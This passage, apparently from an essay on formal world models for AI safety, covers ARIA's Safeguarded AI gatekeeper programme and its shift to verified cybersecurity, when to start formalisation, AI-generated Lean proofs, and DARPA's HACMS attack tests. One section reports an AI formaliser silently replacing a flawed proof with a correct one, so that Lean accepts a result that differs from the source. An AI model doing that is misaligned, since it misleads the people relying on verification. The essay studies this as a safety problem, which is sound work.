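FuturICT had the clearest use for formal definitions, because its simulator would have joined models from many teams. Guarino saw "great opportunities for ontologies" in the project, and its planners wanted to add meaning to their data. But an ontology would only have helped them join their models. To prove that a policy could never cause a shortage, they would also have had to assume limits on how people might behave. Helbing regarded randomness as an essential part of society, and he wanted the project to explore possibilities rather than rule them out.

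Exact definitions would also have helped the brain modellers compare work from different laboratories. Proofs would have been much less useful, because the modellers didn't know most of the connections in a human brain and had no specification of what a correct brain should do. Proof is more promising for a narrow medical device. An engineer could prove, without modelling the patient's thoughts, that an implant never delivers more than a set current.

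For Destination Earth, a formal model could put a guaranteed limit on the error in a simulation. But small errors in weather forecasts grow. If an error of 0.1°C doubles every two days, it reaches 12.8°C after two weeks. A guaranteed temperature range would have to allow for at least that much error, which would make it too wide to be useful.

Weather forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting points. If 15 runs produce a flood, they might estimate its probability at 30%, which is enough for a council to move its pumps. A safety proof needs stronger evidence than these runs can provide. Even if none of the 50 runs produces a flood, and they are a fair random sample of what the model allows, the council can be 95% confident only that the model's probability of a flood is below about 6%. Weather services never asked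 for formal models because their customers can act on estimated probabilities.

They could still help someone who needs a proof. The insulin model might assume that the outside temperature never exceeds 40°C, which is low enough for the cool boxes to work. Weather services have decades of temperature records and scored forecasts, so they can estimate how often that assumption will fail in a particular city. No public body keeps comparable records of how often drivers leave parcels with the wrong neighbour.

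## Safeguarded AI, a British programme that narrowed its aim

Safeguarded AI, which the British research agency ARIA launched in 2024 with £59 million, aimed to prove that AI systems would not cause harm, whereas FuturICT, the Human Brain Project and Destination Earth aimed to predict or explain. No other public programme has come as close to paying for formal world models for AI safety. By 2026, ARIA had dropped much of the original plan and was looking for teams to verify security software.

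### From the Open Agency Architecture to a gatekeeper

Dalrymple published his Open Agency Architecture in December 2022, before he joined ARIA. He wanted to avoid relying on a single powerful AI agent that decides what to do and then does it. His proposal divided the work into stages that people could inspect. Humans and AI systems would build a model of the world and agree on which outcomes were acceptable. AI systems would then search for a plan and prove that it met those requirements, and nothing would act on the plan until the proof had passed.

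Dalrymple had extremely broad models in mind, but he was more cautious about the AI systems themselves. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2023), he accepted that people might never verify a fully general system, but thought they could use one to write specifications and solutions that they could then check.

The programme he designed for ARIA was more modest. Its 2024 thesis proposed modelling only the parts of the world that matter to a particular task. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI system doing that task act only within agreed safety limits. To build the gatekeeper, experts would write the model and the specification with help from AI systems, and other AI systems would search for a proof that the probability of harm stayed below a set limit. If the proof failed, a more cautious backup system would take over.

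Dalrymple thought the usual safety tests could not give this kind of assurance. A company that tries 10,000 questions on a chatbot learns little about the questions it didn't try, or about what happens when users build the chatbot into larger programs. Expert attackers find more problems, but they can't try everything either. A proof could cover infinitely many starting conditions if the model included them.

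He divided the programme into three parts, each of which was meant to answer a common doubt:

- A modelling language and tools, for those who thought nobody could formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine learning, for those who thought provably safe AI systems would perform too badly to compete.
- Trial applications, for those who thought companies would ignore such systems and buy ordinary AI.

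Dalrymple's final aim was for rival countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers until the world could defend itself against rogue AI systems. In his simplified model, their willingness to agree depended on how many years this would take and what share of unrestricted AI's profit they could earn in the meantime. He guessed that people expected 30 years and 3%, which would make the agreement unattractive even if everyone kept to it. On somewhat better terms, everyone would gain from an agreement, but each party would gain more by breaking it. Below about 15 years and above about 5%, each would have a reason to keep to it as long as the others did. He hoped that a successful programme would change expectations to 13 years and 6%.

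These numbers are guesses, but they show how much the plan depended on persuading people outside Britain, and a working demonstration might not have persuaded them.

### One language for vans, cool boxes and patients

Modellers already have good languages for different parts of the insulin service. A differential equation can describe how a cool box warms up. A Markov process can describe a van that switches at random between running and broken down, with chances that depend only on its present state. A Petri net can track doses as they move from the depot to the van to a patient. ARIA wanted a common foundation, or "substrate", in which people could express and combine all of these.

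Suppose insulin leaves the depot at 5°C on a 35°C day and must stay below 8°C. Its temperature rises at a rate of k times the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, with time measured in hours, so it reaches the limit after about 0.105/k hours. k depends on how often the driver leaves the box open, and the modeller knows only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.02. The insulin could therefore reach 8°C after anywhere from 5.3 to 10.5 hours.

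The round normally takes 4 hours. One round in 50 includes a breakdown, and half of all breakdowns last longer than 75 minutes. Even with the worst value of k, only those long breakdowns can spoil the insulin, so the chance of spoilage is at most 1%. The Petri net can then use this limit to count the doses that reach patients in good condition.

In the example, the modeller has a probability for breakdowns, which statisticians would call Bayesian uncertainty, but only a range for the driver's habits, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. ARIA wanted the language to keep the two kinds separate, because inventing a probability where only a range is known would make the final figure look more reliable than it is.

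A specification could also compare the AI system with doing nothing. For instance, it could limit the probability that a patient who would have had enough insulin without the new scheduler runs out with it. Someone still has to choose the limit, and ARIA funded six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy to work on such questions.

Dalrymple wanted the programme's researchers to create what he called a meta-ontology, a framework in which others could write their own ontologies and models. Differential equations are one such framework, since people can use them to describe cool boxes or planets although the theory contains no concept of either. The researchers did not set out to list what exists in the world, as Cyc's staff had. Dalrymple's reason came from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the world is too complicated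 for researchers to build their own ideas of it into AI systems.

ARIA bet on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Petri nets, electronic circuits and the structure of computer programs can all be drawn as diagrams of objects connected according to rules, so one theory of such diagrams might cover them all. ARIA compares its greatest ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of SQL, the standard language for databases. Codd's model made it much easier to store facts about customers and orders, but companies still had to collect them.

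The call for proposals from theorists offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, and ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on Petri nets in Tallinn and on verifying machine learning in Southampton, Edinburgh and Glasgow. Together, the theorists would write a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages, which programmers would then implement.

ARIA also wanted a new kind of database for AI agents, which would accept a claim only if it came with a valid proof. Suppose one agent lengthens an insulin delivery round while another replaces the cool boxes with cheaper ones. Each change may be safe alone, but together they could let the insulin get too warm. An ordinary version-control system might merge the two edits without reporting a conflict, because they affect different lines of text. ARIA's database would identify the temperature limit that the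 combination breaks.

CatColab, a free web tool, illustrates this way of modelling. It comes from the Topos Institute, an American non-profit that works on applied category theory. ARIA lists CatColab among the works that inform or extend the programme's thinking, and Topos's British organisation has one of the theory projects. A user first chooses a "logic", such as Petri nets or diagrams of cause and effect, which determines what the model can contain. Several people can then edit the model together, as they would an online document.

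In a cause-and-effect diagram, a user could record that late deliveries increase hoarding, hoarding reduces the depot's stock, and a larger stock reduces late deliveries. The loop's two negative links cancel out, so late deliveries tend to cause more late deliveries. CatColab can find such loops automatically, and it can also run simulations for some kinds of model. This would help a depot manager see an unnoticed risk. A safety proof would also need to establish that patients hoard insulin and the most they would hoard, and the diagram would show neither.

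### The £18 million machine-learning award

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one British non-profit, which would train AI systems to write models and proofs. Companies and universities could help set it up but could not run the work. ARIA set strict restrictions because a method for making AI systems meet any specification would also work for harmful ones. Applicants had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders and explain in up to 40 pages how they would govern, fund and protect the organisation.

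ARIA paid several teams to prepare proposals, then cancelled the award without choosing anyone. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple recalled saying shortly before the 1 October application deadline that he would probably select no team. Recent AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and he now expected that many of the skills he needed would emerge without a special project. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to the modelling language and tools instead.

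AI progress is a credible reason for this decision, at least for writing proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, who gave general-purpose language models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, but the non-profit's work would have included extracting models of real systems from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and measurements. Language models seem less reliable at that kind of task. In the experiment by Djaffal and colleagues, most of the AI-written models of simple games ran correctly but did not match the reference.

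Before the cancellation, the non-profit was due to take over maintenance of the programme's software in August or September 2027, under the 2025 timetable. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA lists maintenance after the programme as something it still has to work out.

### From supply chains to software security

The trial applications were to involve cyber-physical systems, in which software affects physical equipment or operations. ARIA first paid teams to study possible uses, and one of them, HASH, interviewed pharmaceutical companies. It then planned to give two to four groups "significant funding" to apply the programme's tools. The groups would have delivered products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

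In early 2026, ARIA dropped this second phase. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best. It said the trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot service. That plan assumed companies might not make the most dangerous systems openly available, and ARIA said AI progress had proved the assumption wrong. A gatekeeper that blocks an insulin scheduler's dangerous plans can't stop a criminal from using another AI system to attack the depot's computers.

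Dalrymple then became technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director. The new thesis, published in May 2026, put cybersecurity first. It said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient.

ARIA chose cybersecurity mainly because it was urgent. Its call for proposals describes AI systems that had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, argued that repairing flaws one at a time would not be enough. AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws about equally well, but defenders also have to install each repair without interrupting a hospital or power station.

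Cybersecurity also needs much less of a world model. ARIA limited its argument to "pure cyber" attacks, which are carried out by sending data to a computer. It excluded attacks that trick staff, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical signals from a machine. A pure cyberattack works only if the software does something its designers did not intend, so proving that the software always follows a correct specification would prevent it, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. ARIA estimated that pure cyberattacks account for only 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

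One of ARIA's suggested targets is a verified server for SSH, the system that administrators use to log in to remote computers. The model used to verify it would need to cover messages, passwords and the order in which the program handles them, but not the administrators' daily work. It would be harder to leave the drivers' work out of a model of insulin deliveries.

The call offered £20 million in total. Three to six "blue teams" would each receive about £2.5–3.5 million to build and verify software, while one "red team" would receive £2–3 million to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review. This solves much of the problem of slow validation, because a team can learn within two months that it has left something out of a specification. Dalrymple had also given faster feedback as a reason for moving towards information technology.

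The first deadline was 1 July 2026. ARIA had planned to inform applicants by the end of that month and start the projects on 1 September. In early December, it still said it would announce the winners "in the coming months". Some teams may already have started work, but ARIA had not publicly named them. It was also accepting more blue-team proposals, but reviewing them quarterly instead of roughly monthly as planned, and warned that it might make no awards in some rounds. The projects must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that starts in April would have time for only about four cycles.

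### What the programme says about demand

ARIA never tried to formalise the world. At £150,000 per person-year, its £59 million would pay for about 390 person-years, or two-fifths of the lower estimate for Cyc. The 2024 thesis also excluded many of the hardest subjects from the trials. Applicants were to choose problems that scientists already understood, could observe in detail and could in principle predict, so that the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts. Modelling stock as it moves through a warehouse would qualify, but modelling patients who start hoarding insulin after a rumour probably would not.

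The changes are therefore little evidence of whether a larger project would work. ARIA did not cite a lack of customers as a reason for ending the cyber-physical trials. Customers may well have been slow to commit, since HASH had found that companies were interested but cautious and that their data were hard to use. But ARIA stopped before the larger trials could show whether any company would rely on a safety proof or pay for the model behind it.

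The gatekeeper plan more clearly lacked users, because it needed governments and AI companies to accept limits on how they used their most powerful systems. ARIA no longer expected them to agree in time, and a better model of a supply chain would not have changed that.

Urgency explains the choice of cybersecurity better than a lack of users or technical failure. If dangerous AI systems are already available, limited money is better spent on software that can be verified in months than on a model that needs years of observations. ARIA's choice was sensible and doesn't show that the slower work is worthless, but it suggests that world models will keep losing funding to more urgent projects when both compete for the same AI safety budget.

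The modelling language has kept its original broad scope, and ARIA's 2026 list of possible uses still includes vaccine supply chains, hospital triage, epidemics and climate. For scientific models in uncertain subjects, ARIA suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. This could reveal that two teams define a delivered dose differently, but it would miss an error they share, such as a wrong assumption about how late a van can be.

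ARIA has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027, but the programme is due to end that December. A new team could therefore test a delivery model on old records but would not have time to run it for a full winter.

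## Whether to start now or wait for AI to do the formalising

ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award because Dalrymple expected AI systems to acquire most of the necessary skills without it. Anyone asked to fund a formal model of the world could reason the same way. If an AI system will soon write in a week what would take a team of specialists years, the funder should wait. Cyc shows the risk of starting early, because its staff spent decades entering rules by hand and language models then learned to answer many everyday questions without them.

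The strength of this argument depends on how fast the tools improve and on whether a project can change tools after it starts.

### The beach and the starship

Astronomers have asked the same question about computers. In December 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when to buy a computer for a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone with a 40-month calculation can start now, or can spend about two years at the beach, buy a much faster machine and finish at about the same time. A shorter holiday gets the job done sooner than either. (A footnote says that the paper took two days to write.)

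For formalisation, let W be the amount of work, r the rate at which a team can do it today, and g the yearly growth rate of r. A project that waits t years and then keeps the tools it starts with will finish after

t + (W/r)e^(−gt) years.

Waiting another month pays as long as it takes more than a month off the remaining work. The project therefore finishes earliest if it waits

t = ln(gW/r)/g years.

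Suppose the job would take 1,000 person-years at today's productivity, the lower estimate for Cyc, so 50 people would need 20 years. If productivity doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the project finishes soonest if it starts in about 3.8 years. Productivity will then be 14 times higher, so the work will take 1.4 years and finish about 5.2 years from now. A job that would take less than 1/g at today's productivity, here about 17 months, should start immediately. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed slower growth, so their threshold was 26 months.

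In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) did a similar "wait calculation" for starships. He described an incentive trap, in which travellers put off leaving because they expect a later, faster ship to overtake them. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his example of a journey to a star six light years away. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, the crew should leave in about 635 years, and the trip will then take 145 years.

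### Upgrading on the way

A team writing a formal model can switch to a new AI system on the day it comes out, which puts it in a better position than the interstellar travellers or the astronomers. The travellers cannot fit a better engine on the way, and Kennedy (2013) assumes that their technology stays as it was when they left. The astronomers buy only one computer.

If the team always uses the best tools, its rate after s years is re^(gs). It finishes at the time T when its total output equals W:

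(r/g)(e^(gT) − 1) = W, which gives T = ln(1 + gW/r)/g.

With the same numbers, a team that starts today and upgrades its tools as it works finishes after about 3.9 years, 16 months before the one that waited and then kept its tools. Waiting can't make the upgrading team finish sooner, but a short delay sets it back very little, because it does only about 7% of the work in its first year and more than half in its last. If it starts a year late, it finishes about five weeks later and saves most of a year's wages.

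The yearly doubling is only an assumption, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

| Productivity doubles every | Best wait if the team keeps its first tools | Finish after that wait | Finish if the team starts today and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 year | 3.8 years | 5.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 years | 6.6 years | 11.0 years | 7.5 years |

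Productivity growth could also stop. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the waiting argument to scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If formalisers' productivity stopped growing on the day a project decided to wait 3.8 years, the job would take 23.8 years instead of 20. Kennedy, quoted in Centauri Dreams, thought it irrational for travellers to delay in the hope of a breakthrough beyond the known growth rate.

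### Four years that AI does not shorten

Recording four winters of insulin deliveries takes four winters, however good the software is. Depots, suppliers and hospitals also have to agree on what counts as a delivery. ARIA wants the people affected by a specification to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and is looking for fair ways to combine their preferences when they disagree. AI may help to prepare for these deliberations, but people still need time to meet and to think afterwards.

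Suppose all this takes four years, on top of the 20 years of writing. Even if AI did the writing instantly, the project would still take four years, so it would be only six times faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) quotes him as saying that the part of a job that processors can't share limits the speed of the whole.

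A project that waits 3.8 years before doing anything cannot now finish in less than 7.8 years. One that starts the measurements and meetings today could finish in four, and only has to decide when to hire the writers. At £150,000 per person-year, 50 writers cost £7.5 million a year. If they can work alongside the people doing the measuring, and the cost of running the AI is ignored, the options are:

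| Writing starts | Project finishes after | Writers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 4.0 years | £29.2 million |
| In 2 years | 4.2 years | £16.2 million |
| In 3 years | 4.5 years | £10.9 million |
| In 4 years | 4.9 years | £6.8 million |

Hiring the writers today instead of in two years costs £13 million and saves about two months. Few funders would pay that much for two months, so it makes sense to delay most of the writing. There is much less reason to delay the measurements, because once they are the slowest part, every year of delay adds a year to the project.

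This is slightly oversimplified, because nobody knows exactly what to measure without at least a rough model, and some checking has to wait for the finished one. If all four years had to come after the writing, even a project that began today would take 7.9 years. Testing the model on old records the writers have not seen would avoid much of that delay, but only if somebody is collecting those records now.

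### How much text AI systems can now formalise

The best evidence on how fast formalisation is speeding up comes from mathematics. The best-known case is sphere packing, the problem of how tightly equal balls can fill space. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016, and in March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began a project to formalise her proof in Lean. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that Gauss, an AI system made by the start-up Math, Inc., completed the final stages in February 2026.

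The team had expected the rest of the sphere-packing formalisation to take six more months with existing tools, according to Math, Inc. (2026). EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that Gauss finished it in five days and then formalised the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on the formalisation, told Scientific American that for the 24-dimensional proof "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". Gauss produced around 120,000 lines of Lean for that proof.

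This looks a lot like Kennedy's trap. The people who started in 2024 had struggled for months with one integral when they learned that Gauss had already proved a version of it. According to the Lean community, Math, Inc. then stopped writing to them, and they found out why more than two months later. But their early start was still useful, because Gauss had their detailed plan of the eight-dimensional proof to work from and could probably reuse some of the resulting definitions in 24 dimensions.

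Math, Inc.'s output has grown quickly. *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (Math, Inc., 2025) describes about 25,000 lines on the distribution of prime numbers, which took three weeks. The size of the company's largest formalisation rose from 3,500 lines in June 2025 to about 200,000 in February 2026, a 57-fold increase in eight months. This growth rate is not an estimate of g, because the projects differed in length and difficulty and the company has not disclosed how much computing power it used.

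*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta, gives a cost for having AI agents formalise a textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics, a branch of mathematics concerned with counting. Some agents wrote the definitions and theorem statements, some proved the theorems, and others reviewed the results. In a week, about 30,000 agents, all running Claude 4.5 Opus, produced 130,000 lines of code, including all 340 definitions and theorems on the target list.

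They estimate the cost at about $100,000, or $200 a page. Around half of the text the agents read was in runs cut short by technical faults, so they expect to reduce the cost to between a third and a tenth of that without better AI. They also think formalisers would need to translate 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks before they could state most modern research theorems. At $100,000 each, those textbooks would cost $100 million to $1 billion. A tenfold fall in price would save up to $900 million, which is a good reason to wait before translating in bulk.

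The work needed to formalise another page depends heavily on what others have already formalised. The textbook needed about 260 lines of Lean per page. For sphere packing, Gloeckle and colleagues give 200,000 lines for 40 pages, or 5,000 lines per page. If a printed page has 40 lines, the De Bruijn factor, which is the size of a formal text divided by the size of the informal text it formalises, is roughly 6.5 for the textbook and 125 for sphere packing. Much of the difference probably arises because Mathlib already contained the foundations for the textbook, which is partly why Gloeckle and colleagues chose it, while sphere packing required much new background theory. Poiroux says that in many areas the building blocks are still missing. Formalising a handbook on refrigerated deliveries would mean creating almost all of them from scratch.

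On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

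Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had ruined one argument and two others that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, which is a minimum error rate because hardly anyone had had time to check them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worried about the ones that Lean had not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and one Lean-verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

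OpenAI could also publish only the successes from thousands of attempts. A team modelling insulin deliveries cannot be selective in this way, because its safety proof depends on every premise.

Formal physics has begun to benefit too. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that formalised part of the mathematics physicists use for systems of many quantum particles, and analyses the gaps between the source and the Lean version. This work needs no measurements, though, so it is closer to formalising the combinatorics textbook than to modelling a cool box.

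### A valid proof of something else

Lean can accept an AI system's proof even when that proof differs from the text the system was supposed to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The AI system was supposed to translate the proof into Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it might believe that the original proof was sound.

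They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a claimed solution to a long-standing problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In one step, the paper controls a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof takes a different route. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

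This is a serious problem for someone who wants to understand the paper. It matters much less for a safety proof, because any valid argument will do if the theorem and its premises are right. The dangerous mistakes are in the definitions and premises. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) gives an example from a logic textbook. One rule lets you conclude that something is true of everything if you can prove it of an arbitrary thing, provided that the proof assumes nothing special about that thing. The first formal version left out that condition, and Lean accepted the definition. With such a rule, a program could assume that one van is late and infer that all vans are.

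Published success rates rarely cover this kind of mistake. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, note that theorem-proving benchmarks usually supply the formal statement, whereas a formaliser has to write it. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), on a probability textbook, added a separate review of whether each statement matched its source. Gloeckle and colleagues had AI reviewers check every change, but they themselves checked only a sample of the important statements, and they accept that some may be wrong. So nobody knows how many of the 5,900 definitions and results in their library have the same meaning as in the book.

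Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They prove that the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but not a careful translation of one text by a team that can consult its author.

### Skalse's expert systems and other tests outside mathematics

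Far less evidence comes from outside mathematics. ARIA now says it is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. These will show how well AI handles large, untidy systems, but a delivery service, unlike a program, has no complete text for anyone to read.

ARIA also funds a study that is much more relevant to this question. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is investigating whether language models can produce large logic-based expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from explicit rules. If they can, a system like Cyc might no longer take decades of manual work. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the study as active, among grants of up to £500,000. Skalse does not seem to have published results from it yet.

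In a comment on the forum LessWrong from 2024 or earlier, Skalse was cautious about the related hope that readable programs could replace neural networks. He wrote that no such program may exist for some tasks, and that where one exists, it may be too hard to find even with powerful AI. He thought a competitive system would probably need some parts that nobody can interpret.

Skalse will not learn much from the number of rules, since a language model can write a million of them in an afternoon. A better result would be a set of rules that predicts records its writers have never seen. The nearest existing evidence is discouraging, because only about a fifth of the AI-written game models that Djaffal and colleagues tested matched the reference. Faster writing does not help much if experts have to correct the rest.

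### What early work can speed up, and what it can spoil

Early work can change g, although the formula for waiting treats it as independent of what the project does. AI systems are improving quickly at formal proof partly because Lean can check their answers, but no comparable program can check a premise about delivery vans. If a good set of tests shortened the doubling time from 12 months to nine, a team that started today would finish about eight months sooner, far more than the five weeks it would lose by starting a year late. The planners of the genome project similarly used their early years to develop cheaper methods before sequencing human DNA on a large scale.

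Mathlib is the strongest argument for early work. People began it when AI could contribute almost nothing. The agents that later formalised the combinatorics textbook relied on its definitions, which would not have existed if mathematicians had waited for AI. A few carefully made models of equipment could similarly provide shared definitions and training examples for formalising deliveries.

The danger is that everyone then has to keep using the early definitions. In the combinatorics project, agents working in parallel defined the same kind of list three times. After somebody noticed, the agents added a shared definition, and two files eventually switched to it. About 8,000 lines depended on the third version, so the agents left it in place and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

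Wrong definitions caused more trouble. Two groups of agents separately defined a complicated rule for exchanging numbers in a table, and each got it wrong in a different way. When a lemma happened to be true under the faulty definition, the agents proved it and moved on, so more proofs came to depend on that definition. When a lemma was false, they wrote comments and found counterexamples but did not trace the problem back to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the reviewing agents made this worse by insisting that no agent break existing proofs.

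All this happened within a week, in a subject with an authoritative textbook. Suppose ten models build on an early one that counts delivered doses at the depot gate, and a later team counts them at the patient's door. The two definitions differ, so the team cannot prove them equivalent. AI should make rewriting faster. When Lean changed versions, Mathlib's volunteers took ten months to update the library, and agents may soon do such work in days. But AI-written proofs may also contain more to rewrite. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much shorter proofs could be if each repeated piece were proved once and reused. Mathlib's proofs already had 73% of the possible saving, compared with 31% for OpenAI's.

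A bad choice about measurement is worse because nobody can undo it. If a depot records only whether each delivery was late, no future AI system can recover how many hours late it was.

### A division of labour between this year and later

The work to start now is mostly slow, cheap, or useful whichever definitions win:

- Recording raw events. A depot can log when each van left and arrived and the temperature in each cool box, without deciding what "late" or "spoiled" means. Later teams can apply their own definitions.
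- Permission and approval. Companies need agreements before they share data, and patients and nurses need time to discuss which risks they would accept.
- One small model, finished and tested, of a cool box or a single depot. It would show the measuring team what it had forgotten to record.
- A set of tests for AI formalisers, with reference models by experts, hidden records, and faults such as a missing condition or a definition that makes every delivery punctual.

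Bulk translation can wait for AI. The engineer who would spend three years translating her hydraulics handbook into Lean could instead have AI agents translate its 500 pages for about $100,000, at $200 a page. That is much less than three years of her time would cost, and the price should fall. The agents would still need her to supply the conditions that the handbook leaves out, but she could write those down now in ordinary English.

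Routine proofs can wait for the same reason. So can a single ontology for everything, since ARIA already thinks that committing to one modelling language would limit what people can do with it later. The facts that go out of date fastest should come last. If a team formalises this year's supply contracts now, most will probably have expired before the rest of the model is ready.

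## Agency programmes, focused research organisations and consortia

People could start logging insulin deliveries and building one small model of a depot now, but someone has to employ them and decide whether the results justify continuing. University grants are a poor fit because they are short and reward papers. Three other arrangements have track records. A research agency such as DARPA can run a programme for a few years. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a non-profit start-up with one technical deliverable and a fixed lifespan. In a consortium, several organisations share the cost of something they all use.

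### What an ARPA director can do

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as program managers, usually for three to five years, and gives each of them money to pursue a goal. It has no laboratories of its own. Each program manager writes the call for proposals and chooses teams from universities and companies, where the researchers remain employed. The manager can move money from a failing approach to a better one without waiting for peer review. ARIA works in much the same way, so it could cancel its £18 million machine-learning award soon after Dalrymple lost faith in it.

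Directors must first convince the agency's leaders. DARPA still uses a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran it in the 1970s. The questions include who would care if the project succeeded and which midterm and final "exams" would show success. Anyone proposing to formalise the world would struggle to answer both, but someone proposing to formalise cool boxes could do so on one page. The exams become milestones in the contracts, and a team that misses them can lose its funding.

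### HACMS and its attackers

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to give vehicles software without the programming errors that hackers exploit, and it was tested unusually well. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three phases of 18 months each. Professional attackers tested the vehicles before the work began and at the end of each phase. All three authors directed the programme at some point, so they had reason to present it well, but the attackers' results are hard to dispute.

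Before the work began, the attackers had six weeks with the designs and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software, ending up with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and proved three properties:

- The software is memory safe, which rules out many attacks that overwrite parts of a program's memory.
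- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The attackers had another six weeks and could not break in.

Real vehicles also contain software that nobody has verified, so in the second phase the team added an ordinary camera program running on Linux. They isolated it from the flight software with seL4, a small verified program at the core of the operating system. This time the attackers began with full control of the Linux part. They destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not disrupt the flight itself. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, flew with similarly arranged software 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

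HACMS succeeded partly because it left so much out. It assumed the hardware was correct and did not model the wind or the operator's judgement. Its proof about messages covers only those that arrive, since an enemy can jam the radio. The programme also inherited seL4, which had taken 13 person-years to build and prove correct, and CompCert, a verified compiler that had taken three. Fisher and colleagues write that these two were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. A programme on delivery models would have nothing so complete to start from.

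CompCert also shows that such work tends to go wrong in what its proofs assume. When other researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the model of the hardware. The researchers found none in the part that had been proved correct.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that verifying an existing system is harder than designing the system and its proof together. An insulin depot could therefore change its service to make it easier to model. If a cool box locks itself and records every opening, the modeller no longer has to guess how often drivers leave it open.

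DARPA doesn't normally maintain what its programmes produce. In 2020 the developers of seL4 set up a foundation funded by its member organisations. A year later the Australian research agency that employed them disbanded their group, but the foundation carried on.

### Machines that build models from papers and data

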